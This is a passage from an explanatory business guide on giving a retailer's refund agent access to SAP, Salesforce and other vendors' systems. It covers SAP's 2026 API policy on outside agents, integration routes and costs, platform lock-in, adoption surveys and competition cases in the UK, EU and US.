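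Before the agent goes live, the retailer should describe it to its broker and ask the broker to state in writing which policy, if any, would cover each of those two events. It should ask again at every renewal, because insurers can add exclusions then. Insurers offering the newer kind of cover will want evidence of how well the agent works, and the retailer can give them its own test results.

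## Getting an agent access to company systems

The retailer's agent can't pay or record a refund without access to the order and accounting systems, and the companies that make those systems can deny it access. In April 2026, SAP barred outside agents from its APIs unless they use SAP-approved routes.

### Why a vendor can refuse a customer's agent

The retailer's contract probably states that the retailer owns its accounting records, but its agent can reach them only by sending requests to software that the vendor wrote and often also runs. The retailer only licenses that software, on the vendor's terms. The vendor can withhold credentials, limit the number of calls per minute, leave a function out of its API or forbid certain uses.

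SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has told customers they don't have to pay for access to their own data, Techzine reported. He also promised to provide APIs but said SAP has to start throttling them when they receive "millions of calls", according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*.

Vendors can sometimes change these terms without asking customers to sign anything. SAP published its API policy as part of its product documentation, according to *SAP’s New API Policy Raises New Compliance and Continuity Risks*, a briefing by the law firm Hunton. Software contracts often require customers to use a product as its documentation describes, so a new documentation page may restrict what existing customers can do. DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, objected to this in *New SAP API Policy* (2026), arguing that SAP hadn't clearly made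 its API catalogue and product documentation part of the contract.

SAP's policy doesn't limit data exports that the law requires, for example when a customer changes supplier. This exception would let the retailer take a copy of its accounts, but it wouldn't let an outside agent post a new entry.

### One accounting entry by four routes

Suppose the retailer keeps its accounts in SAP's software, and the agent has to record that $80 for the split boots went back to the customer's card. (The retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

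The agent platform can call SAP's API directly. It sends the date, account numbers, amount and order reference in a fixed format, and gets back a document number. This is the cheapest route because it needs no model beyond the one that decided on the refund. SAP would reject an entry whose two sides didn't balance, but would accept one that used the wrong account.

With MCP, the agent finds a tool, such as "record refund," and supplies the order number and amount. An MCP server then makes the API call. In SAP's description of this setup for agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the agent presents a token, SAP's MCP Gateway checks it and applies limits, and the request reaches the accounting system with the user's identity attached. Reading the tool's description adds a little cost, but a well-designed tool can save money overall because the model doesn't have to process a long technical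 response.

A badly designed tool can be dangerous. SAP warns that connecting MCP directly to its raw APIs creates "a significant risk of incorrect business transactions" when an agent writes data. SAP has an interest in this warning because it sells the alternative, but the point is plausible, since a model that has to fill in 40 fields could get any of them wrong.

The retailer's agent could instead use A2A to ask SAP's agent, Joule, to record the refund. Joule would choose the accounts and make the entry, and it may have better information about the retailer's accounting structure than an outside agent does. Using a second model costs more, though Techzine's estimate of "double the cost" is probably too high here. If the retailer's agent calls its model ten times to settle the refund and Joule needs two more calls, the number of model calls rises by a fifth.

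The agent could also use the screen as a person would. It signs in, looks at an image of the page, fills in the form and clicks "post". This works even with old software that has no API, but it is slow and fragile. If the entry takes 15 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the entry without an error only 86% of the time. A redesigned form could lower that rate.

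| Route | Cost | Predictability | Record of what happened | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API call | Lowest | The same request produces the same entry | SAP's log shows the account that called, but perhaps not that an agent was behind it | SAP |
| MCP tool | The API call, plus the MCP server and the model's reading of the tool | Fixed once the model has chosen and filled in the tool | The MCP server can log each call by agent | SAP, or whoever runs the MCP server |
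| A2A request to Joule | A second model's work, plus any fee | Joule chooses the steps | The retailer logs the request and reply, while Joule's steps are in SAP's systems | SAP |
| Operating the screen | A model call for almost every action | Lowest, and sensitive to changes in layout | The entry may look like an employee's unless the retailer keeps the agent's log | SAP, if it detects the agent or enforces its licence terms |

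The retailer can close any of these routes by withdrawing the agent's account. SAP can close the first three at its own servers, but it would find screen operation harder to stop because the agent's clicks look much like a person's.

### What SAP's policy forbids

SAP dates the policy to 27 April 2026, but Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advised customers on 24 April to check their integrations against it. SAP had published earlier versions, which attracted little attention, according to the security company SecurityBridge.

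SAP (2026) prohibits using its APIs with autonomous, partly autonomous or generative AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes it has endorsed for that purpose (section 2.2.2). It also forbids customers from getting around the controls through proxies, custom code or "impersonation techniques" (section 3). SAP may slow down, suspend or end the access of a customer who breaks the policy.

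The rule requires a company to use an endorsed route when its outside agent carries out business processes in SAP's accounting software. Developers can still use Microsoft's Copilot to write SAP code, according to CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*.

The rule is less clear for a mixed design, in which the retailer's agent decides that a refund is due and then starts a fixed workflow that calls the API in the same order every time. SAP's Thomas Saueressig told Techzine that companies can use the public APIs for fixed automation, but Techzine concluded that this permission wouldn't apply if an outside agent had started the process. The policy covers "interaction or integration with" AI systems, which is broad enough to support Techzine's reading, so the retailer shouldn't assume that a fixed workflow exempts its agent.

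SAP's main endorsed routes are:

- A2A requests to SAP's own agents through its Agent Gateway, the route SAP prefers
- MCP tools that a customer creates from its existing APIs and publishes through the MCP Gateway, part of SAP's Integration Suite
- MCP servers that SAP provides for agents built in Joule Studio, its tool for making agents
- SAP Business Data Cloud, for copying large amounts of data into analytics systems

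### The separate block on bulk transfers

On 9 June 2026 SAP released a security patch that blocks certain bulk data transfers through ODP-RFC. Companies have used this interface to copy large volumes of data out of SAP, for example to load each day's sales into an analytics system. These transfers don't have to involve an agent. SAP says it built ODP-RFC for internal use and never designed it for large outside transfers.

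*SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), an essay by the research firm Forrester, warned in May that a manufacturer copying finance data to Microsoft Fabric this way would lose the connection on 9 June. But customers can suspend the block until 31 December 2026 while they change methods, according to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a report by the American SAP user group ASUG. They can also get the same data through another interface, ODP over OData, which SAP had no plans to restrict at the time.

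The block could still affect the retailer's agent indirectly. If the agent looks up orders in a nightly copy made through ODP-RFC, that copy will stop updating once the block applies. The agent might then refuse a valid refund because it can't find last week's order. SAP provides a tool for checking whether a company uses the interface, but cautions that a clean result doesn't prove there are no forbidden calls.

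### What SAP's routes will cost

Forrester reported that SAP made it free to use Joule Studio 2.0 and run agents on it until the end of 2026, with no cap on free A2A use. As of May, SAP hadn't published 2027 prices for Joule Studio, A2A requests, heavy use of the Agent Gateway or data leaving Business Data Cloud. A customer that still has no written price in December will have only a few weeks to find out what it will pay in 2027.

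The MCP Gateway comes with the two higher editions of Integration Suite, Enhanced and Premium, so a customer on a lower edition may have to upgrade. Techzine, which called the gateway an "agent tax", reported that SAP would also charge per call.

If the retailer's agent records 7,000 refunds a month, a fee of $0.05 per entry would cost $350 a month. A fee of $1 would cost $7,000, about half of the $13,600 monthly saving calculated in the previous section. The bill would also depend on the unit SAP charged for. If it charged per message and Joule often asked a follow-up question, the bill could double.

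Forrester compares the free period to Microsoft's early pricing of Teams, which it describes as "free to adopt, priced to entrench". Forrester is guessing at SAP's motives, since vendors also give new products away to get people to try them. But a customer that builds its processes around Joule this year will find it hard to refuse next year's price. Whatever SAP's motives, it is sensible to follow Forrester's advice to try the product while it is free and to write a price ceiling into any renewal signed in 2026.

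### SAP's reasons and its critics' objections

SAP's best argument is that agents can generate too much traffic. Christof Momm, a software architect at SAP, told the ASUG webinar on 30 June that agents with too little information often resort to trial and error and so make many more calls. In some products, SAP had already slowed down certain customers to keep them from degrading service for others. The figures behind this come only from SAP, but the problem is real wherever customers share servers.

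The problem may not require a special rule for agents. A limit on calls would protect the servers from a runaway script just as well, and Techzine argues that SAP could have tightened its limits instead. The case for a special rule is also weaker for companies that run SAP's software on their own servers, because an overactive agent there mostly slows down the company's own systems.

Security is a better reason to treat agents differently. Momm cited an attack on LiteLLM, software that AI products use to connect to models, and warned that MCP creates new openings for attackers. SAP wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. These are good rules for any agent, including SAP's Joule, but they don't justify favoring SAP's agents over outside agents that meet the same standard.

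SAP also has a commercial reason for the restrictions. In a sponsored article on the news site VentureBeat, SAP argued that an agent following an order through delivery, billing and accounting also absorbs the data model that SAP has built over five decades. SAP's policy separately forbids using its APIs for competitive analysis. Protecting its design may be reasonable, but it has little to do with keeping servers stable, which lends some support to DSAG's complaint that the restrictions seem to go beyond what is technically necessary.

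SAP's assurances about existing integrations go further than its written terms. DSAG understood that the policy would initially apply mainly to new customers and contracts, and SAP's presenters later told ASUG that it wouldn't invalidate anything already permitted. But Forrester correctly pointed out that the policy itself contains no such protection. According to SAPinsider, VASPP, an SAP partner, expects SAP to enforce the policy when contracts come up for renewal. A customer with an existing contract is therefore probably safe for now and should negotiate before renewing.

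Partners have a different problem, because many of their products use interfaces that SAP never published. *SAP's API Clampdown Aims for Controlled AI Data Access* says they will probably have to redevelop significantly, and will lose features where no official equivalent exists. Partners at SAP's May conference told Techzine they expected the strategy to fail in the long run, and used phrases such as "walled garden". Although they spoke anonymously, they had little to gain by exaggerating, because they earn their living from SAP's products.

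Some of the early criticism was too strong. Forrester wrote that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule agents, but the same article described the MCP Gateway as a route for agents. By mid-July, the German consultancy All for One saw no general lock-out, though its *SAP API Policy* (2026) warned of practical consequences for companies that use ODP-RFC or unpublished APIs.

SAP's timing is harder to defend. It banned direct access for outside agents in April but didn't begin rolling out the MCP Gateway until 30 June. The Agent Gateway, its preferred route, still hadn't shipped in early July. For about two months, SAP was telling customers to take a different route when the main alternatives weren't ready.

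### Later revisions and the interoperability claim

SAP softened its position over the summer. In an FAQ that it summarised in June, SAP said customers can use any company's AI platform if it connects through an endorsed route. It also promised to discuss a problem with the customer before restricting access, and not to block access automatically.

Those answers are more generous than the policy, which allows SAP to suspend access without a conversation first. When a participant in the ASUG webinar raised the difference, SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the answers explain how to work with it day to day. SAP (2026) reserves the right to update the answers "from time to time", so a customer shouldn't rely on them in a dispute.

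The most important change is that SAP now allows MCP servers from other companies. In May, Saueressig told Techzine that A2A through Joule was the only way to connect outside agents. By the end of June, customers could also use third-party MCP servers, provided they secured the servers, logged every call, respected the API limits and accepted the operational risk. Momm said customers would use them at "their own risk".

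SAP's permission is circular, however, because one of its conditions is that the customer follows the full API policy, especially the ban on agents outside endorsed routes. SAP lists third-party MCP access among its reference architectures, so it presumably now regards a server that meets the conditions as endorsed. A customer would be safer getting SAP to confirm this for its particular server.

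SAP does not appear to have withdrawn the ban itself, and its developer guidance written since April still cites section 2.2.2. In practice, as of December 2026, an outside agent can use SAP's data, but only by a route SAP accepts and on terms SAP can change.

In October, SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, went further when asked about outside agents, saying that SAP had made sure, through its agent gateway, "that there is full interoperability" (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). Yet on 22 November SAP still warned in its architecture guide that the Agent Gateway did not yet support two-way communication with outside agents, and said this should arrive soon.

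The two statements may be partly compatible. SAP's guide also describes an outside agent calling Joule through the gateway, and Joule calling outside agents through a separate connection. The retailer needs only the first to record a refund. It should still test the connection before relying on it, because SAP's gateway uses version 0.3.0 of A2A, while the standard has reached version 1.0. Even if the connection works, "full interoperability" here means that outside agents can talk to SAP's agents, not that they can call SAP's APIs directly.

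### How open Salesforce and ServiceNow are

Techzine contrasts SAP with two rivals that opened their systems to outside agents in spring 2026. Salesforce's Headless 360 offers more than 60 MCP tools, along with APIs and typed commands. An outside agent can use them to create a record, run a report or start a workflow. ServiceNow's Action Fabric lets outside agents use the workflows and approval chains customers have built on its platform. In both cases, the agent can start a fixed process without a second model interpreting the request.

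For the retailer, that is an advantage over sending requests to Joule. But Techzine's phrase "complete openness" is an overstatement, since both companies still control access and charge for it. Salesforce includes Headless 360 in its reported agent revenue, so it clearly expects to earn money from it. Its Enterprise edition has long allowed 100,000 API calls a day as standard, plus 1,000 per user licence. The retailer's 330 daily refunds, at four calls each, would use only about 1,300 calls, but an agent that repeatedly searched years of customer records could reach the limit.

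ServiceNow sells much of its AI in prepaid units called "assists". A buyer should ask whether an outside agent uses assists when it starts a workflow, and whether failed attempts use them too.

In May 2025, Salesforce also changed Slack's API terms to stop outside apps from copying messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies or indexes of them, or using them to train large language models. Slack said the change would protect customers' data. Glean, whose search product relied on indexing such data, told its customers that the change would make it harder to use their own data with their chosen AI platform.

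Slack also set a much lower limit for commercial apps outside its official marketplace. These apps could make one request a minute for a channel's message history and receive at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, reading 10,000 messages takes about 11 hours. Slack exempted apps that companies build for their own use, which can read the same number of messages in under a minute.

These rules matter if the retailer wants an outside agent to learn from staff discussions of unusual refunds in Slack. The agent could search for a relevant message when it needs one, but its vendor couldn't keep a searchable copy of all the messages. Salesforce is more open than SAP about actions in its main product, but in Slack it has closed off a kind of access that some competitors depended on.

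### The Salesforce demonstration and the Diageo case

At a conference in autumn 2026, Salesforce showed an agent entering suppliers in SAP without human help, which started an argument over whether the agent had broken SAP's policy. Salesforce argued that the agent had used SAP's ordinary user interface, through service accounts, and hadn't called the protected APIs directly. *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that experts disagreed. Some saw a clear breach of the spirit of SAP's policy, while others considered it an unregulated grey area.

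Neither side's reading is clearly right. Salesforce can reasonably argue that section 2.2.2 restricts the use of APIs and doesn't mention screens. SAP could reply that its policy also bans "impersonation techniques" for getting around its controls. It could add that modern screens often call APIs in the background, and that other companies' applications aren't allowed to interact "in any manner" with unpublished APIs.

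The demonstration shouldn't reassure a buyer much, because SAP could suspend the retailer's access to its accounts if it objected, while Salesforce would lose little. The retailer should ask Salesforce to put its interpretation in the contract and to accept responsibility if SAP disagrees.

An earlier dispute between SAP and its customer Diageo, a drinks company, also involved Salesforce. Diageo had built two systems on Salesforce's platform, one for its sales representatives and one through which customers placed orders. Both exchanged data with SAP through SAP's own integration software, which Diageo had paid for. In February 2017 the High Court in London ruled that the people using these systems were indirectly using SAP, and that Diageo's licence for the integration software didn't cover that use.

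The judgment found Diageo liable for additional fees but left the amount to be decided later. Techzine describes this as a ruling that Diageo owed more than £54 million, which was the amount SAP claimed. Techzine also writes that SAP pursued the brewer AB InBev for a reported $600 million and that the two companies settled.

In 2018 SAP introduced another way to charge for indirect use, based on the number of documents, including accounting entries, that outside systems create. The retailer could therefore owe licence fees for its 7,000 refund entries even if the agent's connection is free.

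The Diageo ruling depended on the wording of one contract, and it doesn't decide whether a vendor can ban agents. But the judge was willing to consider the people using SAP through a connection, not just the connection itself. If an agent enters data for shoppers or suppliers, or signs in through a service account as Salesforce's did, a customer needs to know whose use SAP will count.

### What shared standards settle

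MCP and A2A standardize the format of requests between products from different companies. The retailer could therefore replace its refund agent without rebuilding every connection.

No single vendor owns either standard any longer. Google created A2A and in June 2025 gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board handles matters such as budget and membership, while MCP's maintainers still control its technical direction.

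SAP sits on A2A's technical steering committee. Fempel (2026) explains in *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* that the company joined the foundation within days of its launch because it wanted to take part while the rules for agents were still being written. SAP also co-chairs a working group on agent identity, which could produce better ways for a system to check which agent is calling and on whose behalf.

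But neither standard requires a company to let an agent in. A vendor can use MCP and still decide which tools to offer, who gets credentials and what each call costs. SAP's programming framework, for example, lets customers turn an application they have written into an MCP server by adding a single line. But SAP warns in *Model Context Protocol Adapter* that this is "not an SAP-endorsed architecture" and that customers must not use it as a gateway to SAP's own application APIs.

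The standards are also still changing. SAP warns that a major revision of MCP will require code changes to both servers and the agents that use them. A retailer will have to do that work itself if it runs its own MCP server, or pay SAP to do it if it uses SAP's gateway.

### Access questions to settle in writing

Forrester recommends getting four commitments from SAP: protection for existing integrations, numerical limits for fair use, 2027 prices and a timetable for publishing missing APIs. A global manufacturer has a better chance of getting all four than a mid-sized retailer does. Even so, the retailer should put these questions to every vendor whose system its agent has to reach, and attach the answers to the contract:

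- May this particular agent read and change our records, and by which named route?
- Does the permission cover a fixed workflow that the agent starts?
- May the agent operate the screen if the approved route fails?
- How many calls can it make per minute and per day, and how much data counts as bulk extraction?
- What will each call, message or entry cost after any free period, what is the most the price can rise, and do we pay for failed attempts?
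- Does the agent need a user licence, and do the shoppers or suppliers behind its requests need one too?
- Which version of the access policy applies, and can the vendor change it before the contract ends?
- How much notice will we get before the vendor slows down or suspends access, and how can we keep paying refunds in the meantime?
- Who holds the log of what happened inside the vendor's system, and how quickly can we get it?

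The retailer should also ask the agent's vendor whether it can end the contract and get a refund if another company withdraws access.

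## Choosing a platform and keeping the ability to leave

Even with access to every system it needs, the retailer's agent depends on suppliers that can change their products or withdraw them. How much damage that would do depends on which parts of the agent each supplier owns and how quickly the retailer could replace them. (The retailer's figures are illustrative here too.)

### Five layers of control

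A supplier can control a business agent through the model, the agent platform, the company data, the control console or the screen that staff use.

| Layer | What its owner can see | What it can charge for | What it can change or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text it receives, such as the customer's email and the refund policy | The amount of text the model reads and writes | How the model behaves, or whether it is available at all |
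| Agent platform | Every step, tool call and result | Conversations, actions or resolved cases | Which models and tools the agent can use, and whether it runs |
| Company data | Each request for a record, and the account that sent it | Licences, API calls and storage | Which functions outsiders can reach, and how often |
| Control console | A list of the company's agents, with their permissions and actions | Users, or the agents it manages | An agent's permissions, or the whole agent if its platform obeys the console |
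| Screen staff use | What employees ask, read and approve | User licences | Which agents and products employees see first |

The layers differ most in how long they take to replace. If its platform supports several models, the retailer could probably change the model in a few days, mostly spent testing. Replacing the accounting system could take a year or more, because staff, reports and other software rely on it. The company that holds the data is therefore in the strongest position in a dispute, even if its own agents are mediocre.

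The refund agent runs without a screen, but staff need somewhere to read the 3,000 cases it hands over each month. If they read them in Slack, Salesforce can put its own agent one click away, and Microsoft can do the same in Teams. A vendor that owns the app where staff read these cases can therefore win the next sale without blocking its competitors.

A vendor that owns one layer can also use it to protect its product at another. SAP, for example, uses its API policy and its control of the data to steer customers towards its own agents.

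### Application vendors

In 2026, Salesforce gave up some control over its interface but kept control of the data. With AIforce, employees describe the display they want and the software builds it (Kelly, 2026, *Salesforce wants enterprises to ‘break free of a shared user interface’*). They no longer have to learn Salesforce's fixed pages.

On 2 December Salesforce added ChatGPTforce, which lets ChatGPT use a customer's Salesforce data and connects to OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots. Salesforce already had similar links to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, said customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls carry over to these tools, Wheatley reported.

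This makes the model and the screen easier for a buyer to replace, since the retailer's staff could move from ChatGPT to Claude without changing any customer records. But it also makes Salesforce harder to leave, because the retailer would have to rebuild each refund rule it had written there.

Salesforce has also been buying companies that make products it lacked. Besides Fin, it agreed in the autumn to buy Braze, which makes marketing software, for about $5.6 billion, and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. The three deals, all announced within five months, total almost $12 billion.

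These purchases matter to buyers who choose a specialist to avoid depending on a large vendor. A retailer that picked Fin in the spring because it was independent had Salesforce as its supplier by the autumn. The product may well improve under a richer owner, but a contract with a specialist should let the buyer leave without penalty if a competitor or another major supplier buys the company.

Application vendors are also moving into each other's markets. ServiceNow, best known for software that routes requests to IT and other departments, has built an AI product to win over Salesforce's customers, according to The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers*. The CODEW reported on 30 November that ServiceNow was aiming for $1.7 billion in AI contract value, but cautioned that such figures can't be compared across vendors because each vendor defines its own.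 This competition gives the retailer a rival quote to use when negotiating its next renewal, though moving customer records between application vendors is the slowest kind of switch.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft presented Agent 365 as a console for managing agents on rival platforms, including those of Salesforce, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that customers had registered 50 million agents in it, according to The CODEW. That count may include forgotten experiments, and it doesn't show how many of the agents do real work or run outside Microsoft's products.

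Other vendors want the same position. ServiceNow calls its platform a control tower, while Workday and SAP are building tools to identify and coordinate agents around the data those companies already hold. A single list of agents is useful to a company that has a dozen of them from five vendors.

A console has limited control over another company's agent, though. Agent 365 can stop the refund agent only if Salesforce's platform accepts the command. The retailer can test this before buying by pressing "stop" in the console while the agent is processing a batch of test refunds, then counting how many more go through.

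Microsoft can also sell the console as part of a bundle. Agent 365 went on general sale in May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Microsoft also included it in Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 package with its office software, Copilot and security tools. A customer already paying about $90 for the office suite and Copilot could get Agent 365 for roughly $9 more. A rival console has to compete with that $9, and the customer may not feel it is choosing a console at all.

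Google and Amazon build their agent businesses on cloud computing. Google sells the Gemini models, a platform for building agents and the office software where staff might use them, so it can supply most of the layers. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore platform runs and manages agents, and its Bedrock service sells access to models from several developers. Large companies often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from the developer (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Amazon can therefore earn money whether a customer prefers Claude or a competing model on Bedrock.

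Buying a model through a cloud provider usually makes it easier for the retailer to switch models, because the bill, the login and much of the connection run through the provider and stay the same. Relying on the provider for these also makes it harder to leave.

### Model developers

OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with vendors whose products run on their models. OpenAI offers Frontier, Presence and tools for programmers who build agents. Anthropic's main product for office work is Claude Cowork, and The Information describes its expansion into tools that automate legal, finance, human resources and sales tasks.

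Both developers may take business from the application vendors, but they still need data those vendors hold, so each side has some power over the other. Salesforce could limit what Claude does with its customers' data. Anthropic could raise the price of the model behind Salesforce's agents or give its newest features to Cowork first. Neither has much reason to do this while their partnership brings in money, but a retailer that signs a three-year contract, which is longer than most of these products have existed, is taking the risk that this will change before the contract ends.

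### The falls in software shares

In early February 2026, software shares fell sharply after Anthropic released Cowork add-ons that handled legal and other office work. Bloomberg put the combined loss for software and financial shares at about $285 billion. Traders called the slump the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS (software as a service). Shares rallied in late summer, then fell again in November. The Information suggested that signs of Cowork's expansion might be one reason for the second fall.

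These falls show that investors expected less future profit from software companies, but not that customers were leaving. A small change in expected growth can have a large effect on a share price. Suppose a company will earn $1 billion next year and investors want a 10% annual return. If they expect profits to grow by 5% a year forever, a standard formula values the company at $20 billion ($1 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)). If they lower the expected growth to 3%, the value drops by about 29%, to $14.3 billion, even if no customers have left.

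Salesforce's results suggest that customers are not leaving in large numbers. Its revenue reached a record $11.63 billion in the quarter to October, up 13% from a year earlier, although part of the growth came from acquisitions such as Informatica. Wheatley reported that Marc Benioff described the licences customers buy for their employees as "durable".

But revenue falls only some time after customers decide to leave. A customer that decided in February to replace Salesforce may have two years left on its contract and will keep paying until it ends. Benioff also said that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts across all customer segments, which would delay any fall in revenue further. Investors could therefore be right about 2029 even if nothing in the 2026 accounts supports them.

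A vendor whose shares are falling may offer generous discounts to keep customers, as Salesforce's willingness to lose money on some AI deals suggests. It may also raise prices for customers who can't leave, or it may drop products that sell poorly.

### Which platforms companies use

In August 2026 the technology site VentureBeat asked companies with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used to coordinate their agents. Of the 162 that named one, 53 (33%) chose OpenAI's, 39 (24%) Google's and 18 (11%) Anthropic's. The remaining third named something else.

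Marshall, who reported the results, also compared how many companies used each platform with how many made it their main one. Of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools, 52 (69%) made OpenAI their main platform. Of the 45 using Anthropic's, only 17 (38%) made Anthropic theirs. But Anthropic had more potential new users relative to its current ones, with 36 companies considering adding or switching to it in the next 12 months, compared with 41 for OpenAI.

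The survey has serious limits. Respondents chose to take part, and mid-sized companies outside the technology industry were overrepresented. Even a random sample of this size would leave OpenAI's lead over Google uncertain. If the two were equally popular, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in six.

In this series of surveys, Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't rebuild their agents every month, so most of that movement probably came from changes in who answered. Marshall therefore calls the August figures a snapshot and not a trend.

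Some of the 53 companies may also be less dependent on OpenAI than the result suggests, because the OpenAI "platform" category included the Agents SDK, a free programming toolkit that can run other developers' models.

Anthropic led OpenAI, however, in payment data from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills. In August, 43.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's index paid for Anthropic's products and 39.8% paid for OpenAI's. This result and VentureBeat's could both be accurate. A company that pays for Claude for its programmers and builds its customer-service agent with OpenAI's tools would count for both vendors in Ramp's data, but only for OpenAI in VentureBeat's. Ramp's figures also leave out many large companies that pay through other systems.

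OpenRouter is a service that passes programmers' requests to whichever model they select. In the week of 7 September, its users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. These users are mostly developers and individuals, and over half are outside the US, so their spending is a poor guide to what retailers buy.

Together, these sources show that OpenAI and Anthropic are both widely used and that no company has a settled lead. The retailer shouldn't choose a platform just because it came first in one source.

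### Three forecasts about who ends up in control

The CODEW predicts that whoever owns the data, the agents' identities and the tools for governing the agents will have the strongest position. The argument for data owners is that everyone else needs their permission. SAP could impose conditions on outside agents, and Salesforce's permissions still applied when it connected its software to ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

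Some evidence suggests that customers will pay for this. In Qualitate's interviews, 75% of the Salesforce customers who had modelled or experienced the cost of using the software without its screens expected to spend more with the company. But customers who have modelled the cost are probably keener than most, and they may expect higher prices as well as more use.

Vellante and Gilbert, who report those interviews, also give the main argument against the forecast. Once employees work in Claude or another company's tool, Salesforce may no longer be the customer's obvious choice for its next purchase. Salesforce's acquisitions also support this argument. It paid $3.6 billion for Fin even though it already held customer-service data for thousands of companies.

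Agents also create valuable records outside the system of record. The retailer's accounts show that it refunded $80, while the agent platform holds the photograph, the customer's explanation and the reason the agent accepted the claim. After a few years, that history may be more useful than the accounting entries for improving refunds.

The forecast that model developers will win is based on how fast they have expanded. In under a year they have moved from selling models to selling agents, platforms and office tools. 44% of VentureBeat's respondents named OpenAI or Anthropic as their main platform.

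The model is the layer a buyer can replace most easily. According to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026), SAP says its Joule Studio offers more than 70 models, partly so that customers don't rely too heavily on one provider. When several developers sell models good enough to handle refunds, none can charge much more than the others, so if they succeed, it will be as owners of platforms that are harder to leave. The developers seem to understand this, which may be why they are building such platforms.

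The third forecast is that buyers will use several suppliers and put a neutral layer between them, so that they can replace any one. Many say they want this. In VentureBeat's survey, the most common answer, given by 33% of 169 respondents, was that they expected to control their agents through a mix of a model provider's tools and outside ones. Another 26% expected to use a model provider's service. Their main worry about leaving control to a model provider was inflexibility across models and tools, named by 28%. Only 16% named lock-in, though the two worries overlap.

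A neutral layer is hard to find. Microsoft and ServiceNow sell consoles for managing other vendors' agents, but they also sell their own. An independent supplier could be bought, and the retailer would need programmers to maintain a layer it built itself. A layer that works with every model may support only the features that all the models share.

These forecasts are partly about different things. A data owner can have the power to refuse access while a model developer gets most of the new revenue, and the buyer may use both. As of December 2026, the evidence is strongest for the data owners' power to refuse, because SAP has used it. It is much less certain that they can turn that power into successful agents of their own. A bank with hundreds of engineers can realistically use several suppliers behind a neutral layer. A mid-sized retailer will more likely have one main platform, and it can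 protect itself more cheaply by being ready to leave.

### Competition cases in the UK, the EU and the US

Competition authorities could make it easier to leave a platform, and several are examining business software. But none of their cases has yet given a customer's agent the right to access another company's system.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest on bundling. It opened an investigation of Microsoft on 14 May 2026 under a 2024 digital markets law, and commissioned research on whether UK customers can switch to alternatives, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal label for firms with entrenched power. It published responses to the proposal on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

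The label would cover operating systems for PCs and servers, office software, security software and databases. It wouldn't impose any rules by itself, but would let the CMA consider them afterwards (EconoTimes, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*, 2026). The main concern is what Microsoft charges customers who run its software on rival clouds. Microsoft argues that the proposed scope is too broad and that customers choose its products for their value. Google, which competes with Microsoft, supports the proposal.

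The part of the CMA's work most relevant to buyers of agents is still at an early stage. The CMA plans to look into whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers can compete fairly with Copilot (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). A rule requiring Microsoft to open its office software to other companies' agents could follow, but not before the retailer has to sign its next contract.

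The CMA has also negotiated with Microsoft and Amazon. In March 2026 it announced that both were taking steps on interoperability and on the fees they charge UK customers for moving data out of their clouds. In October the CMA (2026) concluded that more could be done, and in November it asked cloud developers about identity and access management, the software that controls who may use what. This software affects agents directly, because if the retailer moves its agent from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, it has to rebuild the agent's permissions in a different system.

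Hale (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, reported on 4 December that the two companies' cloud businesses could soon become "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Act imposes extra duties on companies that other businesses can't easily avoid. The European Commission began investigating whether the cloud businesses qualify in November 2025. Once the Commission designates a company, it normally has six months to comply.

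An earlier competition case took more than five years to resolve. Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with its office software. In September 2025, the Commission accepted binding promises from Microsoft, including one to sell the software without Teams at a lower price. By then Salesforce had bought Slack, and Teams had been widely used for years.

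SAP's case ended sooner but covers much less than its timing might suggest. In July 2026, three months after SAP restricted outside agents, the Commission made a set of promises by SAP legally binding. They concern maintenance and support for SAP software that customers run on their own servers. The European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns* lists the main ones:

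- Customers can split their SAP software into parts and choose a different support provider, or none, for each.
- They can end licences and the related fees in certain cases, such as insolvency or a failed project for which SAP was responsible.
- A customer whose workforce shrinks by at least 10% over two years can cut 10% of its licences and support costs.
- SAP has to abolish the fee for returning to its support after a break and reduce the back payments it charges.

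The promises apply worldwide for ten years, and an independent trustee monitors them. SAP (2026) gives their start date as 10 July. If SAP breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without first proving that it broke competition law.

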